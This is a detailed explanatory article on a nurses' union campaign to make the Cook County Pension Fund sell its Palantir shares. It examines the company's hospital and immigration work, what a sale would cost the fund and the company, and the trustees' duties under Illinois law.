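MaineHealth, a nonprofit hospital group whose nurses belong to the union, appears to use Palantir for paperwork. Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee say the software automates MaineHealth's communications with insurance companies, citing a Palantir video from September 2025. Hospitals exchange many messages with insurers, for example to contest a refusal to pay for treatment. Automating this work would not affect how many nurses are on a ward, but it could give the software access to patients' diagnoses and treatment records.

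The general purpose of the software is public, but the union says that MaineHealth has refused to disclose the full extent of its work with Palantir, including how it protects data about patients and staff. In its statement to NPR, Palantir said generally that employees with access to a customer's data do not store it or use it for the company's own purposes.

Palantir's contract with New York City's public hospitals gives some reason to want more detail. According to the campaign fact sheet, it allowed Palantir to remove identifying details from patients' health information and use the result for "purposes other than research". The hospitals dropped the contract in March 2026. This permission is not evidence that Palantir used the data that way, and the quoted clause leaves the other purposes undefined. Still, the clause is broader than a patient would expect from Palantir's statement, and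 MaineHealth's nurses could reasonably ask whether their employer agreed to something similar.

Nurses also fear that Palantir will pass hospital patients' records, including their citizenship status, to immigration agents. There is no known case of this. The Medicaid data reached ICE through CMS, which holds records on patients across the country whether or not their hospitals use Palantir. If a hospital canceled its contract, that would remove one possible route to ICE, but ICE could still get records through CMS, as it is documented to have done.

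### Gaza

National Nurses United says Palantir has a partnership with Israel's Ministry of Defense to support its "war effort" in Gaza. The union calls the war a genocide, citing Israeli human rights organizations, an association of genocide scholars and a United Nations special committee, and says that more than 1,500 health care workers have died in it. Israel denies committing genocide. Elizabeth, the county nurse who spoke in Chicago, blamed Palantir for deaths there, but the union gives no evidence in its statement connecting the company's software to particular attacks. In its letter to EFF, which is mainly about immigration, Palantir does not mention Gaza. It says only that it chose several years ago to build principles of international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how armies may fight, into its defense software.

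### Federal contracts

The union's figures for Palantir's government business mix money received with limits on future spending. The $2.5 billion it reports for 2009 to 2025 is money received, an average of roughly $150 million a year. The union also lists the $10 billion defense agreement and two DHS contracts, one for $1 billion and one for $30 million for a system to identify immigrants for deportation.

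The union calls the last of these, signed in February 2026, a "$1 billion contract". Harrison describes it more precisely as a five-year agreement worth "up to" $1 billion. Under such an agreement, agencies can order software and services up to the maximum and pay only for what they order. If DHS used the whole amount, it would spend an average of $200 million a year.

The $10 billion defense agreement is also a maximum, so adding it to the $2.5 billion would greatly overstate what taxpayers have paid Palantir so far. The ceilings do show how much the government is prepared to buy, and by that measure the union is right that the relationship has grown quickly.

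Only part of this money concerns immigration. Biometric Update puts the contracts behind ICE's Palantir systems at $160 million. The $1 billion agreement covers DHS as a whole, and the defense agreement is for the military. The union says the defense agreement will let federal agencies share data and give them "unprecedented surveillance power". Palantir replies that separate contracts with different departments are not evidence of a plan to combine their data, and that any sharing it handles must comply with privacy law.

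### Cook County's own hospitals

There is no public evidence that Cook County Health uses Palantir. The campaign fact sheet does not name it among Palantir's hospital customers, though the list is explicitly incomplete. Elizabeth's complaint that executives were rushing to replace nurses' judgment with technology may therefore describe HCA better than the hospital where she worked.

A hospital without a Palantir contract can still be connected to the company indirectly, by sending information to an accreditor that has one. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that inspects and accredits more than 80 percent of US hospitals, announced a partnership with Palantir in May 2025 to change how it gathers and uses patient safety data.

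The sharing of Medicaid data matters more to county nurses, because their patients' records can reach ICE through CMS whatever software the hospitals buy. Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee say some immigrants already avoid medical care for fear of deportation, which would be a particular problem for a hospital system that promises to treat people regardless of immigration status. Selling the pension fund's shares would not stop CMS from sending the data, but it would end the only known financial tie to Palantir that Cook County's nurses have through their jobs.

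## The $28 million holding and what selling it would do

The nurses' union says the Cook County Pension Fund holds $28 million of Palantir stock, but nobody else is known to have confirmed this. If the figure is right, Palantir makes up about 0.2% of the fund. Selling the stock would barely affect the fund's finances and, judging by most economic research, would affect Palantir's even less. The publicity from a sale might have more effect, but that is harder to measure.

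### Where the figure comes from

The union does not appear to have published a source for the number or said what date it refers to. Purge Palantir, the coalition that the union has joined, compiled a list of about 30 pension funds that own Palantir shares and gave it to Sludge. That list seems unlikely to be the source, because it covers state-level funds and Cook County's is a county fund.

Federal filings are unlikely to help either. An institution that controls at least $100 million in US-listed shares must list them every quarter on Form 13F, which the Securities and Exchange Commission publishes. Anyone can look up New Jersey's Palantir shares this way. But whoever makes the investment decisions must file, and in Cook County those are outside managers. Their filings would normally combine the county's shares with those of their other clients.

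Some public funds in Illinois publish their holdings anyway. IMRF, the state's fund for municipal employees, published a separate detailed list of investments with its *2024 Annual Financial Report*. No such list is known for the Cook County fund.

A public records request could settle the matter, but it might be slow. In February 2020 a data company called Preqin asked the Cook County fund for a list of its private equity, real estate and similar investments. *Illinois Open Records Law*, the correspondence that Parker (2020) began on the records site MuckRock, shows that the fund replied on November 16, almost nine months later. The pandemic may explain some of the delay. If the union got its number through a similar request, it could have been months old by the time of the rally.

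The union's $28 million figure is plausible. Cook County Pension Fund's *Report to the Governor and General Assembly* (2021) shows 33.9 percent of the county fund in US stocks, which would be about $4.5 billion of a $13.2 billion fund. Ohio's public employee fund had 0.4 percent of its reported stocks in Palantir in March 2026 and 0.5 percent three months earlier, according to HoldingsIntel's *Position history for Public Employees Retirement System of Ohio's holdings in Palantir*. At those proportions, Cook County would hold $18 million to $22 million. The union's figure is somewhat higher, perhaps because the fund has more in US stocks than it did in 2021 or because one of its managers favors Palantir.

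### How many shares $28 million buys

The number of shares the fund owns can't be worked out from the $28 million figure without a date, because Palantir's price has swung widely. Other pension funds' filings list both the number of shares and their value, so dividing the value by the number of shares gives the price at the end of each quarter. New Jersey's 777,067 shares were worth $138,124,000 at the end of 2025, or $177.75 each, according to MarketBeat, a stock market news site. Ohio's filing gives a price of about $146.30 at the end of March 2026. By the end of September the price was about $187, based on HoldingsIntel's figures for both New Jersey and Pennsylvania's school pension fund.

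The filings do not list the stock's price at the end of 2024, but it must have been below $89, because Sludge reports that the stock more than doubled in each of the three years through 2025.

| Date of the $28 million valuation | Price per share | Shares held | Value of those shares on September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Under $89 | Over 315,000 | Over $58 million |
| End of 2025 | $177.75 | About 157,500 | About $29.5 million |
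| End of March 2026 | About $146.30 | About 191,400 | About $35.8 million |

The date in the first row is possible because pension funds publish their annual accounts months after the year ends, and campaigners often work from old reports. But a holding of $58 million would be about 1.3 percent of the fund's US stocks, roughly three times the proportion in Ohio, so one of the later dates is more likely. In that case, if the fund kept all its shares, they would have been worth $30 million to $36 million by the end of September.

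### How the fund could hold Palantir

The 2021 report shows that managers who choose their own investments ran 61.4 percent of the money, counting the small forest preserve fund. The rest was in passive portfolios, which include index funds. One index manager, RhumbLine, ran a little over half of the passive money, or about $2.8 billion. Palantir is in the S&P 500 and also attracts managers who pick stocks, so the fund could easily own it in more than one portfolio. To divest fully, the board would have to find and deal with each holding.

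Palantir would be easiest to sell from a separately managed account whose manager chose the stock. The board would add a ban on Palantir to the manager's written guidelines, and the manager would sell the shares, probably within a day. At a commission of two cents a share, selling 191,400 shares would cost about $3,800. Judging by the 2021 report, the fund's managers paid about $630,000 in commissions on all their US stock trades in the first nine months of that year.

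An index portfolio can be a separately managed account too, in which case the county fund can tell the manager to hold every stock in the index except Palantir. The portfolio's return will differ slightly from the index's. Suppose Palantir is 0.5 percent of the index and rises 40 percent in a year while everything else rises 10 percent. A portfolio without Palantir would trail the index by about 0.15 percentage points, or $4.2 million on $2.8 billion. If Palantir fell 20 percent instead, the portfolio would beat the index by the same amount.

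Divesting is harder in a pooled fund, where many investors put money into one portfolio and each owns a share of the pool rather than the stocks themselves. Cook County could not order the manager to sell Palantir, because the manager also holds the stock for the other investors. It would have to persuade the manager to sell, move to a pool that excludes Palantir, or withdraw its money and open its own account. Moving could mean searching for a new manager and paying higher fees. It would also involve far more than $28 million. If Palantir were 0.5 percent of the pool, Cook County would have to move $200 for every dollar of Palantir it wanted to sell.

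That would still be ordinary work for the fund. Under its 2020 policy, the Cook County Pension Fund keeps a list of specialist firms that bid to carry out large transfers between managers. In 2025 it moved $598 million of large-company "value" stocks to a new manager, according to Dakota's *September 2025 Public Pension Brief* (2025). That account probably held little or no Palantir, because value managers look for shares that are cheap compared with earnings, and MarketBeat put Palantir's price at about 219 times its earnings.

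### What a sale would mean for the fund

The most precise figure for the fund's total assets, $13.21 billion, comes from an undated Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute profile, *County Employees' and Officers' Annuity and Benefit Fund of Cook County*. It is close to the roughly $13 billion the fund had at the end of 2023. The $28 million holding is 0.21 percent of $13.21 billion, or 21 cents of every $100.

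If Palantir's price halved, the fund would lose $14 million, or 0.11 percent of its assets. The fund expects to earn 7 percent a year, or about $925 million, so the loss would equal five or six days of expected investment income. It would also equal 2.4 percent of the county's 2026 contribution, and the county would make up the money over many years. The trustees regularly make decisions involving more money. At one meeting in March 2024, they committed $50 million to a single real estate fund (Bailey 2024, *Cook County Commits 50M to Real Estate*).

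Some investors think Palantir's shares could fall by much more than half. Sludge quotes Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, as arguing that they are worth $46. Andrew Left, who also bets on falling prices, valued them at about $40. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, says that traditional ways of valuing companies "no longer apply" to its business. Most analysts also disagreed with Burry and Left, and MarketBeat reported an average price target of $194.42. If the fund owned 191,400 shares and the price dropped from $187 to Burry's $46, the fund would lose about $27 million, or 0.2 percent of its assets.

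So trustees who think Palantir is overpriced have a reason to sell, but not an urgent one, and those who expect it to keep rising have an equally weak reason to hold. Past moves in the share price have been a poor guide to later ones. Selling 191,400 shares at the end of 2025 would have raised $34 million and avoided a $6 million loss over the next three months, but selling them at the end of March would have missed a gain of nearly $8 million by September.

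The fund would reinvest the money from a sale, so the financial effect would depend on how Palantir performed relative to the replacement investment. If the board had sold $28 million of shares on the day of the rally, each ten-percentage-point difference between their subsequent returns would have meant $2.8 million to the fund, as a loss if Palantir did better and a gain if it did worse.

### What divestment has cost other investors

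The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest public pension fund in the country, opposes divestment. In an August 2025 document that Sludge cites, CalPERS argues that divesting leaves a fund less diversified, makes its returns more volatile and loses money.

CalPERS decided in 2000 to sell its tobacco stocks, which then did very well. Its consultant Wilshire later estimated that the decision had cost the fund about $3 billion by the mid-2010s. That was around 1 percent of the roughly $300 billion CalPERS held at the time. The trustees voted in 2016 to keep and extend the ban.

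One theory for why tobacco did so well is that when many investors refuse to own a stock, its price falls, and the remaining buyers get the same profits for less money. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that pension plans and similar institutions held less alcohol, tobacco and gambling stock than other investors did, and that these stocks returned more than comparable ones. This is a problem for campaigners who want divestment to be effective at no cost to the fund, because the more a boycott lowers the share price, the higher the returns that investors who ignore it can expect.

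*Fossil Fuel Divestment and Portfolio Performance* (Trinks, Scholtens, Mulder and colleagues, 2018) compared portfolios of US stocks with and without fossil fuel companies from 1927 to 2016. Leaving those companies out did not significantly hurt performance after allowing for risk.

These studies are about whole industries. Excluding one company affects diversification much less, though it can still mean missing large gains. Palantir's share price more than doubled each year from 2023 through 2025, so a holding worth $28 million at the end of 2025 would have been worth less than $3.5 million at the end of 2022. A fund that sold it then would have missed more than $24 million in gains, minus whatever it earned on the replacement. But nobody could have counted on those gains in 2022, and a trustee today has no good reason to expect them to be repeated.

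The precedent set by selling Palantir could cost the fund more than the sale itself. If the board drops one company at the request of some members, others will ask it to drop weapons makers, oil companies or firms that do business in countries they object to. If each exclusion affected 0.2 percent of the fund, twenty would affect 4 percent, and the board would spend time on every one.

### Palantir and the fund's other AI stocks

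Selling Palantir would do little to protect the fund from a slump in AI stocks. The Equable Institute, a pension research group, estimates that state and local pension funds had $578 billion to $707 billion in AI-related companies at the end of June 2026, or 9 to 11 percent of their total assets (John, 2026, *Public pensions have $578 billion riding on AI stocks*).

The true share is probably higher. According to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*, Equable counted the AI stocks of only the 25 largest pension systems, but its percentages divide them by the assets of every system in the country. The ten most exposed of those 25 systems had between 10.4 and 18.7 percent of their assets in AI.

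About 85 percent of the money was in 15 companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft, and Palantir was not among them. Much of this exposure is a side effect of investing in index funds, which put the most money into the companies with the highest market value.

A fall in one of the biggest companies, such as the chipmaker Nvidia, would matter much more to the fund than a fall in Palantir. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent between October 6 and November 20, 2026, a period in which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, abruptly resigned. They jumped 31 percent when the board reinstated Huang, but ended November about 36 percent below their peak. John cites an estimate that Nvidia makes up about 2.5 percent of the average public pension fund. If Cook County's fund held the same proportion, it would have had about $330 million in Nvidia, and the fall through November 20 would have cost it about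 $157 million on paper, eleven times what it would lose if Palantir's price halved.

Anthony Randazzo, who runs the Equable Institute, told John that many trustees do not know their full exposure to AI, and he wants every fund to audit it. An audit would be much more useful than a vote on Palantir to a Cook County trustee who is mainly worried about money.

### What a sale would do to Palantir

When a pension fund sells shares on the stock market, another investor buys them. Palantir neither pays nor receives anything, and its contracts with ICE and hospitals don't change. A sale can hurt the company only indirectly, mainly by lowering its share price. A lower price makes raising money by issuing new shares more expensive and reduces the value of the shares Palantir gives its employees.

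The fund is far too small to have that effect alone. Left's valuation implies that Palantir has about 2.4 billion shares, which at $187 each were worth nearly $450 billion. The fund's $28 million is about 1/16,000 of that. Some economists think prices are more sensitive to buying and selling than older theories assumed. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimated that a dollar moved into the stock market as a whole raises its value by about five dollars. The effect on a single company should be smaller, since investors can easily switch between stocks. Even if a $28 million sale reduced Palantir's value by five times that amount, the price would drop by about six cents a share.

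Campaigners would answer that they want many funds to sell, and the best-known precedent is the boycott of companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied how share prices moved when institutions divested, when lawmakers imposed sanctions and when companies left South Africa. They used event studies, which compare a stock's return around an announcement with the return predicted from the wider market's movement. If a stock that usually moves in line with the market falls 1 percent on the day of an announcement while the market rises 1 percent, the method attributes the two-point gap to the announcement. The gaps they found were close to zero. In their view, the boycott was a "sideshow" for financial markets, though the study did not test whether it had put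 political pressure on the South African government.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) explains why the effect is so small. When some investors sell a company's shares, the remaining investors have to hold more of them. They accept the extra risk only if they expect a slightly higher return, so the price falls a little and the company's cost of capital rises. The size of the rise depends on how much of the world's money belongs to the investors who refuse to buy, how large the targeted companies are compared with the market, and how closely their shares move with other shares. If they move closely together, investors need little extra return to hold more of one and less of another.

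With realistic numbers for all three, Berk and van Binsbergen calculated that divestment by socially conscious investors raised the cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. A company that had required a 10 percent return from a new project would now require about 10.004 percent, and would go ahead with nearly all the same projects. Investors with more than 80 percent of all investable wealth would have to divest to raise the cost by a full percentage point. They also looked at companies entering or leaving a leading index of socially responsible stocks, and could not detect an effect.

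Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors who want to change a company should keep their shares and use their votes. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of companies that can cut pollution or other harm at some cost to their profits. In the model, shareholders who care even slightly about the harm will vote to reduce it, because each one bears only a small part of the cost while all of society benefits. Voting produces the best result for society if more than half of the shareholders care at least slightly, whereas selling does so only if everyone cares a great deal.

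This argument for engagement is good at most companies but weak at Palantir. A special class of shares gives its three founders, Karp, Thiel and Stephen Cohen, 49.999999 percent of the votes, even if they sell most of their ordinary shares. Almost every other shareholder would have to vote together to outvote them. Broccardo and colleagues also found that when most shareholders are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither works well. A vote against founders who hold nearly half the votes is a similar situation, so the paper, which people often cite against divestment, gives some support to divesting from Palantir. Engagement can still produce information or embarrassing publicity without winning a vote, as New York City's comptroller has tried to do with letters.

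### Stigma and publicity

Many supporters of divestment accept that it does little to share prices and defend it as a way to damage a company's reputation. *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), the best-known version of this argument, looked at earlier campaigns, including those against tobacco and South Africa, and found that the direct financial effects were small. But the campaigns made their targets look disreputable, which can put off customers, suppliers and job applicants. Nearly all the campaigns were followed by laws restricting the companies or industries involved. It is hard to know how much divestment contributed to these laws, since industries that are already unpopular tend to attract both boycotts and new laws.

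National Nurses United reasons similarly about its whole campaign. It says that the nurses' protests, along with complaints from politicians and Palantir's staff and customers, have put the company's business at risk and made its brand "politically toxic". New York City's decision to drop its hospital contract in March 2026 fits the claim that customers can be put off, though one lost contract is little threat to a company with billions of dollars in federal business.

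An article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir stock faces scrutiny due to public pension investment exposure* links Palantir's reputation to its share price, questioning whether the company can keep its unusually high valuation if institutional investors "have to work harder to explain why they own the firm". The article acknowledges that the stock was still performing well, and the stock rose by more than a quarter between the end of March and the end of September, while the union was protesting. The price might have risen further without the protests, so the increase does not disprove the argument, but investors as a group were evidently not abandoning the stock.

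The size of a sale matters much less for stigma than for the share price. If a hedge fund quietly sold $1 billion of Palantir, few people outside finance would notice. If a public pension board voted to sell $28 million because of the company's work for ICE, the vote would probably make the news in Chicago, and campaigners elsewhere could cite it to their own trustees. To have that effect, the board would have to announce the sale and give a moral reason for it. If an index manager dropped the stock without explanation, the trustees would avoid an argument, but the nurses would get almost none of the publicity they want.

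Palantir's mix of customers also limits the effect of stigma. A hospital group has to worry about its nurses and patients, and a city agency about voters, so either might drop a supplier that had become an embarrassment. But the Trump administration wants the immigration enforcement that the protesters object to, so a Chicago pension board's vote is unlikely to change its view of the company.

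## What the retirement board may do, and how it responded

The retirement board has the power to sell the fund's Palantir shares, and no Illinois law specifically requires or forbids a sale. Whether a sale would be lawful depends mainly on the trustees' reasons and how carefully they decide. As of December 5, 2026, the board is not known to have responded publicly to the nurses. The outcome of a November committee meeting, where nurses planned to speak, is also unknown.

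### The trustees

The county's comptroller and treasurer control the two unelected seats on the nine-member board. The Illinois General Assembly's *Board created*, the section of state pension law on the board's membership, allows each of them to serve a two-year term or choose a county employee who knows the office's work to serve it instead.

Nurses, like other county employees, need at least five years of service to run for one of the three employee seats, and only county employees may vote in those elections, according to Counsel Stack's *Board elections* (2026), a copy of the statute on a legal research site. The health system has about a third of the county's jobs, so its staff could easily decide a close election.

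It is unclear whether any current trustee is a nurse. *Cook County Annuity & Benefit Funds (CCPF)*, a profile by Altss, a company that sells data on investors, names Lawrence Wilson as the board's president and Tracy Reed as chair of its investment committee, but does not name the other trustees. Wilson has also served as the county's comptroller.

Unions have won seats on the board before. Kevin Ochalla, an assistant public defender and president of a union local, was elected in 2017 and ran again in 2020. AFSCME Council 31 (2020), the Illinois branch of a large public employees' union, called Ochalla the first of its members to serve on the board. AFSCME Council 31's *Notice* (2021) urged retirees to elect Kulmeet "Bob" Galhotra, a former president of the same local.

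Changing the board through elections would be slow, because trustees serve staggered three-year terms. One county employee seat is up for election every year. One county retiree seat and one forest preserve seat are up in 2027, and another of each in 2028. If no current trustee supported divestment and its supporters won every election from the fall of 2026 onward, they would hold four seats by December 2027 but would not have a majority until December 2028. Persuading current trustees could be much faster.

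### From public comment to a sale

A nurse who wants the board to divest can start by speaking at a meeting. *Cook County Pension Fund*, a review by the Chicago nonprofit newsroom City Bureau, notes that public bodies covered by the state's Open Meetings Act must let the public address them. City Bureau found no public comment policy for this board as of December 2019, so it is unclear how to sign up or how long a speaker gets.

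The trustees don't have to answer, and they generally can't vote on a sale the same day unless it is already on the agenda. The act requires a public body to post its agenda at least 48 hours before a regular meeting and to list the general subject of any resolution up for a final vote. The fund's staff prepare the agendas and, under the 2020 investment policy, report to the trustees on issues that concern public pension funds, so the executive director could raise Palantir without waiting for a trustee to ask.

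The demand would go next to the investment committee, which recommends investment policies to the board. All nine trustees belong to this "committee of the whole", so a majority that supported a sale in committee would probably support it again when the board voted.

Before that vote, the trustees would normally want advice from staff and from the fund's investment consultant, which was Callan in 2020. They could also settle how much Palantir the fund owns. A custodian bank, BNY Mellon in 2020, holds and values the fund's investments, so staff should be able to check the union's $28 million figure in a day or two.

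If the board voted to sell, staff would write the ban into the managers' guidelines. The board can dismiss a manager at any time, which gives it some leverage even over managers of pooled funds. Cook County says the board meets monthly, so a decision could reasonably take two or three months from the first public comment, allowing time for advice, a committee discussion and a final vote.

### The investment policy

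The latest known public version of the investment policy is dated December 31, 2020, and the board may have revised it since. The 2020 version excludes some companies for political reasons, which gives the nurses a limited precedent.

Under the policy, managers must not buy securities of companies on a list of those that do business in Sudan, and must report every quarter on whether they have complied. The board concluded that such investments were not in members' economic interests, relying on findings by the US government that Sudan sponsored terrorism and genocide, and a finding by the Illinois legislature that investments there were unduly risky. The terrorism finding was already out of date, because the United States had removed Sudan from its list of state sponsors of terrorism two weeks before the policy's date.

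The trustees could not justify excluding Palantir in quite the same way. No government body has made a comparable finding that Palantir is too risky to own, and the federal government is one of its biggest customers. The trustees would have to reach their own conclusion about the company.

The Sudan rule also does not require divestment. A manager that already owns shares in a listed company may keep them but may not buy more. If the board copied this rule for Palantir, the fund could hold its existing shares indefinitely, and the union would get only half of what it asked for.

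Speakers at the August rally wanted pension money used locally. The policy, like state law, encourages investments that help the Illinois economy, but it prohibits the fund from sacrificing returns to subsidize a particular group.

### The duties in the Pension Code

Section 1-109 of the Illinois Pension Code sets out the trustees' main duties. They must act "solely in the interest" of members and beneficiaries, and for the "exclusive purpose" of providing benefits and paying the fund's reasonable expenses. Lawyers call this the duty of loyalty, and it is the hardest duty to reconcile with a sale made on moral grounds.

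The section also requires the care, skill and diligence that a "prudent man" familiar with such matters would use in running a similar enterprise. The Cook County Pension Fund calls this the standard of a prudent expert in its policy. A trustee can't excuse a careless decision by saying that nurses or public defenders know little about finance. Trustees without the expertise to judge an investment need advice from someone who has it.

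Trustees must also diversify the fund's investments to reduce the risk of large losses. Selling Palantir would hardly affect diversification, since the union estimates that the stock makes up about 0.2 percent of the fund. The fund had $14.8 billion at the end of March 2026 (Mackanych, 2026, *Cook County commits $150m to Pantheon's fifth global infrastructure fund*).

Under the code, a trustee who breaches these duties can be personally liable for the fund's losses, and the state attorney general, another trustee or any member of the fund can sue. In the 2020 policy, the fund promises to cover trustees' reasonable costs from litigation over their work. That lowers the personal risk, but a lawsuit would still be expensive and unpleasant.

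The code also limits dealings between a fund and connected parties. Justia's *2023 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2023) lists any employee organization with members in the fund as a connected party, which includes the nurses' union. The restrictions are meant to prevent deals such as selling a fund's property to a union below its value. Selling Palantir shares to unconnected buyers at the market price would give the union no money or property, so these rules should not prevent the sale.

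### Sustainability factors

Illinois law also requires pension boards to consider more than a company's accounts. A board must have a written investment policy that addresses "material, relevant, and decision-useful sustainability factors", according to Counsel Stack's *Investment policies* (2026). It must file any new version with the state's Department of Insurance within 30 days, so a Palantir exclusion written into the policy should appear in a public record.

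The Cook County fund's 2020 policy lists five kinds of factors: corporate governance, the environment, social capital, human capital, and a company's business model. "Social capital" here means a company's relationships with outsiders such as customers and the public. The Illinois Sustainable Investing Act of 2019 gives human rights, customer privacy and data security as examples of social capital factors, and these are close to the nurses' complaints about deportations and Medicaid records.

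But under the law, trustees are to consider such factors "within the bounds of financial and fiduciary prudence". If a dispute over patients' data led several large hospital groups to cancel their contracts with Palantir, the lost revenue would clearly be relevant to an investor. If the same dispute upset many people but the company lost no business and faced no new legal risk, the dispute would be much harder to call financially material.

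The law does not dictate what trustees do after considering these factors. They could study Palantir's record on privacy, conclude that the share price already reflects the risk, and keep the stock. The nurses can fairly ask whether the board has looked at the issue, but the sustainability rules don't require it to sell.

### The state's list of restricted companies

Illinois requires some pension funds to divest from certain companies. Section 1-110.16 of the code creates a list that includes companies that boycott Israel, companies with certain ties to Iran or Sudan, and for-profit companies that contract to shelter migrant children. The last category is the closest to the nurses' concerns about immigration, but selling software to ICE would not put Palantir in it, because the company does not run shelters.

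The section applies to the state-level retirement systems and the Illinois State Board of Investment, but not to the Cook County fund, which a different part of the code governs. Even if the state added Palantir to the list, the county's trustees could still keep the fund's holdings in it. They may also sell holdings in a company that the state has not listed, as long as they meet their general duties.

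Legislators could try to extend the restrictions to local funds. Illinois attempted that once with Sudan, and a federal court struck the law down.

### National Foreign Trade Council v. Giannoulias

In 2005, during the Sudanese government's campaign in Darfur, Illinois passed a law to keep public money away from companies connected to Sudan. The law covered both state and local pension funds. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, challenged it together with several municipal pension funds and pensioners. Alexi Giannoulias, then the state treasurer, was the lead defendant.

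Judge Matthew Kennelly of the federal district court in Chicago ruled for the challengers in February 2007. He held that the provision on state bank deposits interfered with federal policy on Sudan, and that the pension provision violated the Foreign Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to burden trade with other countries.

Under the "market participant" doctrine, a state spending or investing its own money can often choose its business partners much as a private company would. Kennelly did not let Illinois rely on that doctrine because the state was acting as a regulator when it told local pension funds what they could do with their investments.

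Illinois responded with a narrower Sudan law for state-level systems, and at the end of 2007 Congress authorized state and local governments to divest from certain companies in Sudan. The Cook County fund kept its own rule, and its 2020 policy still uses the term "forbidden entities" from the law that Kennelly struck down.

The ruling is a limited obstacle to the nurses. If the retirement board chose to sell Palantir, it would be managing its own portfolio as an investor, and nobody would be ordering other funds to follow. Palantir is also an American company, and the complaints about ICE concern domestic policy. The board would come a little closer to the problem in *Giannoulias* if it cited the war in Gaza, though a single fund's sale of an American stock would still have little to do with foreign trade.

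Opponents might instead argue that the board was punishing a company for working for the federal government. In *United States v. King County* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that King County, Washington, had discriminated against ICE's contractors by trying to stop companies at its airport from servicing ICE's charter flights. The comparison to divestment is weak because the county was trying to prevent companies from doing the work, whereas a pension fund that sells its shares leaves Palantir as able to serve ICE as before.

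### The Baltimore case

The best-known American ruling in favor of divestment by a public pension fund is from Maryland. In 1986 Baltimore passed ordinances requiring its employee pension funds to sell their investments in companies that did business in South Africa. The funds' trustees sued the city, arguing among other things that the ordinances unlawfully changed their duties to members.

Maryland's highest court upheld the ordinances in 1989, in *Board of Trustees v. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore*. It accepted a finding that divestment would initially cost about one thirty-second of 1 percent of the funds' assets, with a continuing cost of about one twentieth of 1 percent a year. The court considered these costs too small to make divestment imprudent. It also held that trustees do not necessarily betray their members by considering the social consequences of an investment. It helped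 that the ordinances phased in the sales and let the trustees suspend the sales if they became imprudent.

The Baltimore funds had to give up many large companies, but the nurses want Cook County to give up only one. One twentieth of 1 percent of the Cook County fund's $14.8 billion would be $7.4 million a year. Selling $28 million of Palantir would lose the fund that much only in a year when the stock beat its replacement by about 26 percentage points. Palantir has had years like that, but the Baltimore court was weighing a cost that would recur every year.

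An Illinois court would not have to follow the Maryland decision, which concerned whether trustees were bound by a moral choice that Baltimore's elected city council had made. Cook County's trustees would instead be making the choice themselves, under a statute that requires them to act exclusively to provide benefits.

### Arguments for and against a sale

The nurses' best legal argument is that the fund can pay pensions just as well without Palantir. Trustees have no duty to own any particular stock, and prudent investors often pass over good companies. The fund could sell its shares at the market price and invest the money in something with a similar expected return. If this leaves members no worse off, the trustees have not sacrificed members' pensions for a political cause.

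Trustees also have financial reasons to be wary of Palantir. Its shares are expensive, a future administration might cut its government contracts, and three of its founders control nearly half the votes. Under the sustainability rules, trustees are to consider governance and business risks like these. A trustee who found these reasons persuasive could vote to sell without making a moral judgment about ICE.

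That argument shows that the board is allowed to sell. National Nurses United appears to go further. The opening of its November 17 announcement, republished by Targeted News Service, refers to a "fiduciary responsibility to divest". Taken literally, this means that trustees would be breaking the law by keeping Palantir, which is much harder to defend. A careful trustee could decide either way, since many public funds hold the stock, index funds buy it automatically, and most analysts did not expect the price to collapse.

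Opponents' best argument is about motive. The statute's "exclusive purpose" wording includes no exception for moral goals, even those that cost little. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the US Supreme Court interpreted "benefits" in a similar passage of the federal law on private pensions to mean financial benefits. That law does not govern the Cook County fund, but an Illinois judge could find the reasoning persuasive. On this view, trustees who sold because they objected to deportations would breach their duty even if the sale cost nothing.

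The fund's members, who include sheriff's deputies as well as nurses, also disagree about politics, and some surely support stricter immigration enforcement. A trustee who treats the nurses' moral views as the interest of the whole membership has no obvious answer to a deputy who, for equally sincere reasons, wants the fund to keep its investment in Palantir.

Even a successful challenge based on motive alone would leave the trustees with no loss to repay if the replacement investments did as well as Palantir. A federal judge in Texas ruled in 2025 that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by letting environmental and social goals influence how it ran its retirement plan, but later awarded no damages. Cook County's trustees would face the greatest risk if they gave purely moral reasons for divesting and Palantir's price then rose sharply.

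A sale would best serve the campaign's main goal if the trustees publicly condemned Palantir, but the trustees would be legally safest if they justified it by risk and return. They could partly reconcile the two by treating public anger as a business risk, provided they had evidence that Palantir was likely to lose contracts because of it. Giving only financial reasons for a decision made on other grounds would be riskier than stating both, because emails and meeting recordings could contradict the trustees in court.

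The board could probably defend a sale that its advisers expected to have no material cost, even if some trustees also had moral reasons for it. No known Illinois appellate decision settles the question.

### The record a careful board would need

Courts generally judge prudence by what trustees knew and did at the time, so the board would need to research the decision before the vote. It would start with a list from the custodian showing how many Palantir shares the fund owned and in which accounts. Its lawyers would advise on how far, if at all, the trustees could consider the nurses' moral objections.

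The investment consultant would then need to estimate how selling would affect risk, return and fees, including the cost of removing one stock from an index portfolio. The trustees might decide that leaving any pooled fund is not worth the expense. They should also see the best case for keeping the stock, and might invite Palantir to reply to the complaints.

If the board sold its Palantir holdings because the company relied on controversial government contracts, the trustees would also need a reason for treating it differently from other suppliers to ICE and the military. A written rule, such as a review of any company whose legal and political risks passed a set threshold, would be easier to defend than a ban on one company after a protest.

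The final resolution should explain why the trustees expect members' pensions to be no less secure after the sale. It could also require staff to report on the results each year and let the board reconsider if costs are higher than expected. If the board decided to keep Palantir, it would be wise to put its reasons in writing too, since nurses who belong to the fund can also sue.

### The board's response

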